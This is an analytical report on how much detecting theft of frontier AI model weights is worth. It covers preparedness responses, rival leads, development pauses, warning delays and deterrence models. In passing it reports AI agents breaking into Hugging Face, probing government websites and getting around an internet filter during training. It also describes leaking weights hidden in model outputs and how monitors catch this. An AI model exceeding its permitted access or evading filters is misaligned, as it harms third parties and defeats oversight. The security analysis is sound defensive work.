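Defences against a biological attack also work outside the developer's service. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders more carefully, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and plan how to develop vaccines quickly.

The benefit depends on who has the copy and what the model can do. The *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for biology. A model reaches the lower one if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, and the higher one if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention. If a state steals a model that has reached only the lower threshold, the novices who would benefit most don't have it, though they might get it later if the state sells or loses its copy.

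Suppose a theft raises the chance of a catastrophic attack by one in 1,000, and the attack would cost $100 billion. The expected harm from the theft is then $100 million. Tighter checks on DNA orders that prevented a tenth of that harm would be worth $10 million if a theft had occurred. If the checks cost $2 million, they would be justified when the probability of theft was above a threshold of 20%, as it would be after an alarm.

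General preparation that averted a fifth of the harm would be worth $20 million, far less than its $500 million cost, and theft alone could never justify it. But the risk of natural pandemics might justify it. If a natural pandemic costing $1 trillion has a 1% chance of happening each year, the same preparation would avert an expected $2 billion of harm a year, and a government should pay for it whether or not it suspects a theft.

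These results depend largely on the one-in-1,000 figure, for which nobody has good evidence. If the figure were one in 20, general preparation would avert $1 billion of harm after a theft, and it would be justified once the probability of theft reached 50%, even without counting its benefits against natural pandemics. An alarm from the original detector would then be barely enough to justify it.

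OpenAI's plans for biology depend on what its models can do. Its framework includes contributing to pandemic preparedness when a model is at the higher threshold. In June 2025, as its models approached the lower threshold, OpenAI outlined how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding testing. In both cases, the company can measure the trigger directly, which it can't do with theft.

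## Would suspected theft change estimates of rivals and the pace of development?

A developer that suspects theft will probably revise its estimate of its lead over rivals. As a guide to action, the new estimate has value only if it changes a choice. The developer could change how fast it builds its next model or how heavily it guards that model, and its government could change what it asks for in talks with the rival's government. The value of a change in pace is the hardest to estimate, because people who agree that a theft happened can still disagree about whether to go faster or slower.

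### What stolen weights give a rival

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which draws on the views of 20 experts, compares stolen weights with stolen know-how. A thief with the weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research. Stolen know-how, such as a better training method, doesn't include a model, but the thief can apply it to every model it builds afterwards. RAND therefore considers some know-how more valuable than any single model, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

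Chips are a serious constraint for at least one likely beneficiary of weight theft. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, from July 2026, Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Stolen weights would spare DeepSeek one such training run, but it would still be 184,000 chips short for the next one.

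According to RAND's figures, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer with 16,000 chips would have to wait about 29 months to train a model that needs 200,000 today, and the leading models would have improved by then. Stolen know-how could shorten the wait. Stolen weights would help less, though RAND notes that they reveal some of the methods used to make them.

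Liang's figures come from leaked remarks to investors, and a chief executive has an interest in what investors believe. Companies can also get around the chip limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand.

As models do more AI research, having a model also becomes more useful for building the next one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A thief could also use a stolen model for AI research, although with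 fewer chips it could run fewer copies and test fewer of their ideas.

### Why a rival's sudden improvement is weak evidence

A developer watching its rivals' models can't tell from a sudden improvement alone whether a rival stole weights, distilled somebody else's model or made a discovery of its own.

Kimi K3 set off an argument of this kind in July 2026. Kratsios and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the distillation of American models as stealing. Transformer pointed out that nobody knew how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a group of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia replied that distillation is a common technique and that policymakers shouldn't confuse it with misappropriation. China's commerce ministry said the American position had no factual basis.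 Neither Transformer's account nor Platformer's describes a theft of weights.

Misleading cost figures can make honest progress look suspicious. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, apparently with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, which RAND attributes partly to algorithmic innovation. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Anyone who mistook $5.6 million for the whole cost would have found the result much harder to explain without theft.

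Suppose a rival makes a sudden leap in 60% of years when somebody steals the weights and in 30% of other years (both figures are invented). A leap then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a 10% prior probability of theft to 18%, which is just too low to justify the $50 million response priced earlier. If the developer had already caught the rival distilling its model on a large scale, a leap would be likely even without a theft. If the chance of a leap were 90% after a theft and 80% otherwise, a leap would raise the probability of theft only to 11%.

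Cheaper distillation weakens the evidence further. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long sessions. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

A leap is more useful when combined with other evidence. If the original detector had also raised an alarm, and the two kinds of evidence were independent, the probability of theft would be 69%. The lack of a leap is only weak evidence against theft, because the thief may be using its copy in private.

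A leap in a rival's capabilities shows that the developer's lead has shrunk, whatever its cause. But a rival that stole a model may be unable to improve on it, while one that reached the same level through its own research can probably keep advancing. A rival's breakthrough may therefore be worse news than a theft for a developer planning several years ahead.

### A lead of six months or one

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival if nobody has stolen its weights, and one month ahead if the rival has them. With the 10% prior and the original detector, its expected lead is:

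| Evidence | Probability of theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 5.5 months |
| An alarm | 53% | 3.4 months |
| A silent year | 5.5% | 5.7 months |

The developer's true lead is either six months or one month, so it can't be any of these averages. An average is good enough if each month of lead is worth about the same, but it can mislead if the developer mainly cares about being overtaken.

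For example, a developer might want to stop for three months of safety work after an alarm. There is a 47% chance that it would then be three months ahead of its rival and a 53% chance that it would be two months behind. Its expected lead of 3.4 months before the pause obscures this risk, because it suggests that the developer would still be slightly ahead afterwards. The probability of theft affects the risk of being overtaken only for delays of between one and six months, and that risk is 53% for any delay in that range. After a shorter delay, the developer would still be ahead even if the theft had happened, and after a longer one, it would be behind even if it hadn't.

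The thief may not be the closest rival, either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American developers are usually at most a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI. If an American competitor is two months behind, a theft that brings a Chinese rival to within one month reduces the developer's lead over its closest rival from two months to one. An alarm would lower the expected value of that lead only from 1.9 months to 1.5. The developer might reasonably keep its plans, while a government concerned with China would see the expected lead over that country fall by two months.

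That government might negotiate differently. If it believed its companies were six months ahead, it could let them slow down for a few weeks without asking for anything in return. If it believed the lead was one month, it would probably want the other country to slow down too. The agreement would also have to cover how the rival uses any model it has already copied, because a limit on new training runs wouldn't restrict that use. Checking how a model is used is harder than checking for new training runs.

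### Whether to speed up or slow down

The argument for speeding up is that a one-month lead leaves little time for safety work before the rival has the same capabilities. If it matters who develops the most powerful systems first, the developer has to rebuild its lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the related argument that if one company pauses to add protections and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

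The argument for delay is that the thief may be able to steal the next model too, in which case finishing it sooner also gives it to the rival sooner. A rival that relies entirely on stolen models will stay behind the developer, so the developer can take the time to find and close the route the thief used without losing its lead. The rival could still use a stolen model more recklessly than the developer would.

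The two arguments rest on different assumptions about whether the thief still has access and whether the rival can improve the stolen model by itself:

| | Rival can build on the stolen model | Rival can't build on it |
|---|---|---|
| Thief still has access | Delay risks being overtaken, and speed risks another theft | Delay, and close the route |
| Thief has lost access | Speed may rebuild the lead | Little reason to change pace, since the lead grows back as the stolen model ages |

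An alarm alone does not show whether the thief could get in again or whether the rival can build on the model. Complete logs may show which route the thief used and whether it is still open. The rival's ability to build on the model depends on its chips and staff, which an intelligence agency is more likely to know about, and on whether the thief took know-how along with the weights. RAND points out that a company might protect its weights much better than its know-how. If so, an intruder who reached the weights could probably have reached the training methods too.

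In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a theft speeds up AI development. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, the sense of an arms race grows, and OpenBrain goes on to build Agent-3. This is fiction, not evidence of how a real developer would respond. Its characters also know that the theft happened, so they don't have to decide how to respond to an inconclusive warning. RAND cites a security forecast from the same project as an example of work that tries to quantify the effects of theft, but does not try to quantify them itself.

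A developer that can't decide between speed and delay gets little from a detector. Suppose a change of pace costs $100 million whether or not theft has occurred. If it has, changing in the right direction averts $500 million in losses and changing in the wrong direction adds $500 million. A developer that is certain of the direction has an action threshold of 20%, and the original detector is worth $15.5 million a year to it. The value falls quickly as the developer becomes less certain:

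| Confidence in the direction | Average loss averted if theft occurred | Action threshold | Detector's value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500m | 20% | $15.5m |
| 80% | $300m | 33% | $5.5m |
| 70% | $200m | 50% | $0.5m |
| 60% | $100m | 100% | $0 |
| 50% | $0 | None | $0 |

Below about 69% confidence, the developer should keep its current pace even after an alarm. A better detector wouldn't help much, and at 60% confidence even a perfect one would have no value.

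On these figures, learning the right direction is also worth nothing without a detector. At a 10% prior, a change of pace averts $50 million on average and costs $100 million, so the developer wouldn't make it. If the developer starts out evenly divided about which way to move, the detector and knowledge of the right direction are worth $15.5 million a year together but nothing separately. It therefore makes sense to work out what a theft would imply for pace before any alarm, particularly since executives will have little time afterwards.

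Tighter security avoids most of this problem, because protecting the next model is useful whether the developer speeds up or slows down. If tighter security had the same costs and benefits as the $50 million response, the detector would be worth $7.75 million a year for security alone. It would be worth less than that for changing pace, unless the developer were about 85% sure whether to speed up or slow down.

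### The lead condition in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has published a rule that links its pace of development to its lead over competitors. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, covers the case where Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The July version ties this label to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably caused in part by automated research.

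Anthropic says that in that position it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Until it has one, it will delay building and releasing models, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".

Under this rule, a theft alarm would count both for and against delay. Anthropic recommends that such an argument show, among other things, that weight theft won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A company that thinks somebody has probably stolen its weights would struggle to show this, which is a reason to delay. But the alarm also makes it less likely that the company has a significant lead, and without one the commitment to delay no longer applies.

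Whether a developer must keep delaying after an alarm may depend on how it measures its lead. Suppose a "significant" lead means at least three months. After an alarm, the developer in the earlier example has an expected lead of 3.4 months, so it must keep delaying if it uses the expected lead. If it instead uses the probability that its lead is at least three months, which is only 47%, it is allowed to stop.

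The rule also requires less evidence to end a delay than to start one. The commitment begins with "clear evidence" about competitors, but ends when Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. An alarm that left theft only slightly more likely than not could be enough to end the delay, and a company losing money during a delay would have an incentive to take a weak alarm seriously. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the rule applies and will have to use its best judgement. By contrast, OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards requires rigorous confirmation of what the other developer has released.

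However, the policy would not force Anthropic to speed up. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in the July version it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the rules don't cover.

Anthropic's earlier policy did not depend on rivals in this way. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the new document is a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. On that view, outsiders can't infer from the policy what Anthropic would do after an alarm.

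### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, though neither gave weight theft as the reason. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to agents that had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India attributed it to an agent that had got around an internet filter during training.

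OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The other events in KTVU's timeline of July to September are intrusions or attempted intrusions by AI agents against several companies, not thefts of weights.

The rule for stopping development in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also depends on capability. Platformer quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The theft of a less capable model wouldn't trigger that promise.

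Anthropic's delay has more to do with theft. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. In a second part on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had caused the decision. The company is using the time partly to set up computing systems that better protect its weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

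Amodei wrote that a full pause in AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. His case for a limited delay depends on having a lead that can be partly given up. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of the six to 12 months by which he thinks American companies sometimes lead Chinese ones, but it exceeds a one-month lead. The net loss of time may be smaller, since Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the delay.

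These decisions show that leading developers will accept weeks of lost progress. They are better evidence of how much progress a response would sacrifice than of what an alarm would add. Anthropic chose its six-week delay without an incident, so it evidently thought the delay was worthwhile at whatever probability of theft it already assumed. A detector could affect that delay only by giving the company a reason to cancel or extend it. Extension is a real possibility, because Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

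OpenAI's pauses are also an imperfect guide because in July the company had a known victim, recorded activity and a great deal of public attention. An internal alarm that left a 47% chance of no theft would put much less pressure on executives to stop a profitable project.

Theft could also undermine a slower pace that a company or legislature has already adopted. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A rival that stole the model on the first day of the wait could use it for research immediately. A developer with a six-month lead would probably stay ahead even after waiting 90 days. If the lead were only one month, the rival might pull ahead during the wait, unless a shortage of chips held it back.

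## How does the value depend on when the warning arrives?

The illustrative detector was worth $7.75 million a year, assuming every alarm came early enough for the response to avert the full $250 million. An alarm that sounds while the thief is still copying the weights may let the developer stop the theft. After the copying has finished, the developer can only limit the damage, and the longer it waits, the less damage it can prevent.

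### Stopping a theft in progress

Suppose a developer can disconnect a data centre from the internet for a few hours. This costs $2 million in lost business and prevents $500 million in losses if somebody is copying the weights at the time (both figures are invented). The action threshold is a 2/500, or 0.4%, chance of theft, so the developer should cut the connection even when it is 99% sure that nobody is copying the weights.

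An alarm must still be strong evidence to pass such a low threshold, because the developer is now deciding about a single hour, and theft is very improbable in any particular hour. A 10% yearly prior spread evenly over 8,760 hours is about one in 88,000 per hour. To raise that above 0.4%, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 350, whereas 2.25 was enough for the yearly decision. A detector with a 50% detection rate can therefore raise a false alarm in at most 0.14% of hours, or about twelve times a year.

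The yearly totals give the same limit. The detector catches a theft in one year out of 20, and each catch saves $498 million after the cost of the cut. That averages $24.9 million a year. Each false alarm wastes $2 million.

| False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | $22.9m |
| 4 | 1.2% | $16.9m |
| 12 | 0.41% | $0.9m |
| 13 | 0.38% | $0 |

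With one false alarm a year, 20 of every 21 alarms are false, but the detector is worth nearly three times as much as it was with the $50 million response.

These figures assume that the cut always comes in time. If half of all thefts finished before the cut, the limit would fall to about six false alarms a year. People may be too slow to make the cut. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. When one criminal group broke in and handed its access to another, the median time before the handover was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. A spy stealing weights may work more slowly, but a developer that wants to interrupt a fast theft probably has to let the alarm cut the connection automatically.

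The test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues can very quickly detect weights hidden in a model's answers. In one setting, an attacker who knew the seed leaked 0.0258 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, and the median alarm came after 85 answers. At roughly 450 tokens per answer, only about 120 bytes had leaked by then. Even if 10,000 servers leaked at that rate at once, each with its own monitor, the thief would have little more than a megabyte when the alarms sounded.

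At the same rate, a secret as small as a 256-bit encryption key could still leak in about 22 answers, well before the median alarm. If that key decrypted a copy of the weights, the thief would also have to take the encrypted file, but cutting the connection would no longer protect the key.

The test limits each monitor's chance of a false alarm to 1%, so 1,000 monitors would produce at most ten false alarms on average. If software updates forced the developer to recalibrate every month, the 1% limit would restart each time, and the maximum average would rise to 120 a year. That many false alarms would be tolerable only if each one disconnected a single server instead of the whole data centre. If the test catches only one theft in ten across all routes, as assumed earlier, the developer can afford about 2.5 false alarms a year at $2 million each, instead of twelve.

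### Making the theft slower

Caps on outgoing data, which make a theft easier to notice, also slow it down. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take at least 100 days. (The limit has to include storage devices that people carry out of the door, which a network limit would miss.)

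Strict limits can also delay honest customers. The paper proposes compressing the text the model sends them, since text usually compresses much better than weights do. For the most capable models, it suggests a stricter arrangement in which a weaker model writes the full reply and the capable model only answers short questions from the weaker one.

Slowing the theft makes false alarms cheaper, because the developer can investigate before it cuts anything. During a 100-day theft, a one-day inquiry lets the thief take only another 1% of the weights. If the inquiry cost $50,000 and never made a mistake, the detector could raise about 500 false alarms a year and still be worthwhile. Real inquiries do make mistakes, so the limit would be lower, but probably far above twelve.

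### When the weights have already gone

Once the thief has a complete copy, cutting the connection achieves nothing, and the developer is back to choices such as the $50 million response. If the $250 million that this response can avert halves every four months after the theft, its action threshold rises because its cost stays the same. An alarm from the original detector still means a 53% probability of theft.

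| Delay between theft and alarm | Loss the response can avert | Action threshold | Detector's value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250m | 20% | $7.75m |
| 2 months | $177m | 28% | $4.1m |
| 4 months | $125m | 40% | $1.5m |
| 5 months | $105m | 48% | $0.5m |
| 6 months | $88m | 57% | $0 |

After four months, the response can still avert half as much as before, but the detector has lost about four-fifths of its value because the costs of responding to real and false alarms haven't fallen with the benefit. After about 5.6 months, the threshold for responding passes 53%, and the developer should ignore the alarm.

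A perfect detector would keep some value for longer, until the delay reached about 9.3 months, when the response would avert less than it cost. But if it reported every theft four months late, it would be worth $7.5 million a year, slightly less than the original detector reporting at once. So a developer choosing between a quick monitor that makes mistakes and a slow audit that doesn't may be better off with the monitor.

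The same trade-off applies after an alarm. If the probability of theft is then 53%, responding immediately is worth about $82 million on average. Waiting for an inquiry that could settle whether the theft happened would avoid a wasted response if the alarm was false, but would reduce the benefit of responding if it was real. On these figures, waiting is better than responding immediately if the inquiry takes no more than about five weeks, before counting its cost.

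### How late warnings tend to be

Four months is a realistic delay. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days before they were discovered, according to Kutscher. That figure covers only discovered intrusions, so the median for all espionage is probably longer. The cases also come from many industries, and AI developers may watch their networks more closely than most organizations.

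The time between a theft and the warning could be shorter than the intruder's stay, because a spy might spend months reaching the weights and copy them in the final week. If the spy copied them early, there might be no record of it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes 90 days as the standard time to keep logs. A developer that followed this practice and found an intruder on day 122 would have no logs from the first 32 days. It might know that somebody had been inside but be unable to tell whether they took anything.

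The developer may not control when the warning comes. In 34% of Mandiant's investigations, the victim first heard about the break-in from an outside organisation, and in another 14% the attackers announced it. Attackers mostly do this to extort the victim, so such announcements would rarely reveal a theft by a state.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its lead

The four-month halving time is an assumption, but there is some evidence about how fast models become outdated. A stolen model is most useful to a thief while it is better than anything the thief could download or build without stealing.

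Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks and found the latest date on which no closed model had been significantly better. A stricter comparison, which required the open model to score higher than the closed one, gave six months.

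The gap between open and closed models may be even longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't tune their models to, and that closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest.

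For a thief working for China, the better comparison is with Chinese models, open or closed. Epoch AI found that these had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Models lose the top position much sooner. Since GPT-4, which led for almost a year, 17 models have led Epoch AI's index, for a median of about seven weeks. This is a poor measure of when a stolen copy becomes useless, because the new leader may be only slightly better, and a copy of the second-best model in the world is still valuable. The new leader may also come from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini.

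None of these gaps is a halving time. An open model that catches up might remove nearly all the advantage of the stolen copy at once, or only some of it if the thief has already built on the copy. Treating each gap as a halving time at least shows how much the choice matters for the $50 million response:

| Assumed halving time | Value of an alarm four months late | Delay at which the detector becomes worthless |
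|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median time in the lead) | $0 | 2.2 months |
| 4 months (open-weight lag) | $1.5m | 5.6 months |
| 7 months (average Chinese lag) | $3.7m | 9.8 months |

So the assumed four months is plausible if the thief's alternative is an open-weight model, and too pessimistic if it is a typical Chinese model. The model's age when it is stolen also matters. If its value falls at the same rate from release, an immediate alarm about a model stolen four months after release is worth no more than a four-month-late alarm about a model stolen on release day. A model stolen before its release stays valuable for longer, since the public hasn't begun to catch up with it.

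### Why danger may outlast commercial value

A stolen model loses commercial value when competitors can sell a better one, but its danger depends on what its targets can withstand. If a hospital leaves a flaw unrepaired for two years, a model that could exploit the flaw in the first month can still do so in the last, even if newer models have made it commercially worthless.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. It still turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do this without the newest model, as long as the model was capable enough and users didn't yet have the fix.

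Defenders also adapt more slowly than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, who argues that a hospital, unlike a ransomware crew, can't change tactics in a week.

Suppose $150 million of the $250 million that the response averts comes from danger that doesn't fade, and the other $100 million is commercial and fades to zero. The action threshold would then never rise above 33%, and the original detector would still be worth $2.75 million a year even if its alarms came years late.

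However, the $150 million would shrink once anybody could download an equally capable model, even though hospitals would be no safer. How long that takes depends on the capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

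The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also warns that the result can't be extended to other capabilities, so the result can't be used to estimate how long a stolen model would remain unusually dangerous in biology.

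It also does not predict when open models will match the large jump in cyber skill that AISI saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A later evaluation by the British and American governments gives some reason to expect a longer wait. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. A stolen copy of one of those leading models could remain more dangerous than anything freely available for more than seven months, so a warning that came six months late could still justify helping hospitals and utilities repair their systems.

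## Does detection help or harm in ways other than informing decisions?

So far, a detector has had value only by changing what the developer does, so at worst it has been worth nothing, unless something forced the developer to respond to every alarm. Decision theory predicts this for someone deciding alone. But thieves can react to monitoring, laws can attach duties to what the developer learns, and false alarms can harm outsiders. These effects can make a detector far more valuable than the earlier figures suggest, or make it harmful even if it is free.

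### Why free evidence can't hurt somebody deciding alone

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. The idea was older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a similar argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

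The $50 million response priced earlier shows how the proof works. With a 10% prior, responding to the original detector's alarms gains $7.75 million a year on average, while responding in silent years loses $32.75 million. A developer that can't see the detector has to treat both kinds of year alike. It can always respond, for a loss of $25 million, or never respond, for zero. A developer that can see the detector responds only after alarms and gets the $7.75 million. In general, if f(j, k) is what action j contributes when the signal is k, then

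Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the payoff from choosing after the signal, and the right side is the payoff from choosing before it. They are equal only if one action is best after every signal.

The evidence needn't be conclusive. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to decision-makers who aren't certain what they observed, as when an intruder may have altered a log. But Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the result can fail for people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, so a board that can't settle on a prior might have a reason to refuse free evidence.

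Good's proof also assumes that looking changes nothing except what the decision-maker knows. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives cases where this is false. In one, you can read a summary of a crime novel before deciding whether to read the book, but learning who did it spoils the book. In another, somebody has filled two boxes with money, and put in less if they predicted that you would look out of the window before choosing. Both problems arise with weight theft. If a legal duty begins when the developer learns of a theft, knowing makes the developer's options worse, as the plot summary does for the reader. A thief who plans around the monitoring is like the predictor, because both act on an expectation that someone will look.

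### When a detector encourages theft

*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) is the standard analysis of attackers who react. It found that an intrusion detector can make a firm worse off, and that any benefit comes from deterring attackers rather than from better detection itself.

A 2007 follow-up by Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, sets out the game in detail. A user of a firm's computers decides whether to attack. An attacker gains µ but, if caught, incurs a penalty β that is at least as large as µ. The firm can't observe the user's choice, so it decides whether to investigate based only on whether its detector has raised an alarm. An investigation costs money, but it exposes any attack and recovers part of the damage. Both sides know the payoffs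 and the detector's error rates.

Without a detector, neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the firm never investigated, the user would always attack, and if it always investigated, the user would never attack and the investigations would be wasted. The firm therefore investigates at random, a fraction µ/β of the time, which leaves the user indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The user attacks just often enough to leave the firm indifferent about investigating, so the probability of an attack equals the firm's action threshold.

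Suppose a theft does $1 billion of damage. The $50 million response averts $250 million of it and exposes the thief to punishment. The developer's action threshold is 20%, so without a detector the thief strikes in 20% of years.

The effect of adding a detector depends on whether its detection rate exceeds µ/β, the critical rate:

- **Above the critical rate**, the developer can deter theft by responding only to alarms. Theft becomes rarer until an alarm barely justifies a response. With the original detector's likelihood ratio of 10, the probability after an alarm is 20% when the thief strikes in only 2.4% of years.
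- **Below the critical rate**, responding only to alarms lets so many thieves escape that theft pays. Silence reassures the developer, which checks less, and theft becomes more common until even a silent year leaves a 20% probability. With the original detector, the thief then strikes in 32% of years.

| Detector (detection rate, false-alarm rate) | Critical rate | Chance of theft per year | Developer's expected loss per year |
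|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% or 60% | 20% | $200m |
| Original (50%, 5%) | 40% | 2.4% | $24m |
| Noisy (50%, 30%) | 40% | 13% | $130m |
| Original (50%, 5%) | 60% | 32% | $292m |
| Original, made more sensitive (60%, 11%) | 60% | 4.4% | $44m |

In the fourth row, a free detector leaves the developer $92 million a year worse off. This doesn't contradict Good, because the loss comes from an increase in theft, which costs the developer about $106 million a year. If the thief kept striking in 20% of years, the detector would save the developer about $14 million a year through better-targeted responses.

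The last row shows that the developer could fix the problem by changing the detector's settings. Making a detector more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, and the table uses the trade-off that Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 11% raises the detection rate to the critical 60%, and the detector becomes very valuable. Raising the detection rate further would add false alarms, which make each alarm weaker evidence. In the model, the best setting therefore gives exactly the critical rate, and the detector's value is never negative there. False alarms don't change the critical rate, but they limit how far theft falls once the detector reaches it, as the noisy detector shows.

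Deterrence also requires the thief to know roughly how good the monitoring is. The follow-up assumes that outside attackers' estimates are right on average. A developer that keeps its monitoring secret might catch more thieves but would deter fewer.

### Would an uncertain alarm deter a state?

The critical rate depends on how the thief's gain compares with the penalty. Suppose an employee could sell the weights for $5 million and would give up $20 million to avoid prison. The critical rate is then 25%, so a fairly modest detector could deter the theft.

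For a state, both numbers are much less favourable. If the weights are worth $1 billion to it and the worst likely punishment, such as sanctions, would cost it $2 billion, the critical rate is 50%. But the state is punished only if investigators confirm the theft and identify the state, and a government then decides to act. If the detector catches 20% of thefts by states, investigators identify the culprit after a quarter of those alarms, and the government acts in 40% of the identified cases, the state faces punishment for 2% of its thefts. Its expected penalty per theft is $40 million, against a gain of $1 billion. Even if the detector caught every theft, the expected penalty would be only $200 million.

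Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu acknowledge that their results depend on somebody enforcing the penalty, and that a detector may be worth less where enforcement is difficult. An earlier version of the model, *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (2002), includes an attacker whose gain exceeds any penalty it expects, and who therefore always attacks, whatever the firm installs. Against a state with these incentives, a detector neither deters nor encourages theft, so its value comes entirely from what the developer does after an alarm, as in the earlier sections.

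A developer could still go wrong by relaxing its access controls because it has a detector. In a numerical example in the follow-up, a firm with only a firewall should set it to block about 55% of illegitimate outside users. If the firm also has a detector, it should block only about 49%, because the detector discourages those who get in from attacking. Making the same change would be a mistake for a developer whose main worry is a state that the detector doesn't deter.

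An alarm that can't identify the thief creates a further problem for governments. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models several potential attackers and one defender, who sees only a noisy signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate against only the guilty one. In the model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they become more aggressive too. Wolitzky told MIT News that always retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran impunity.

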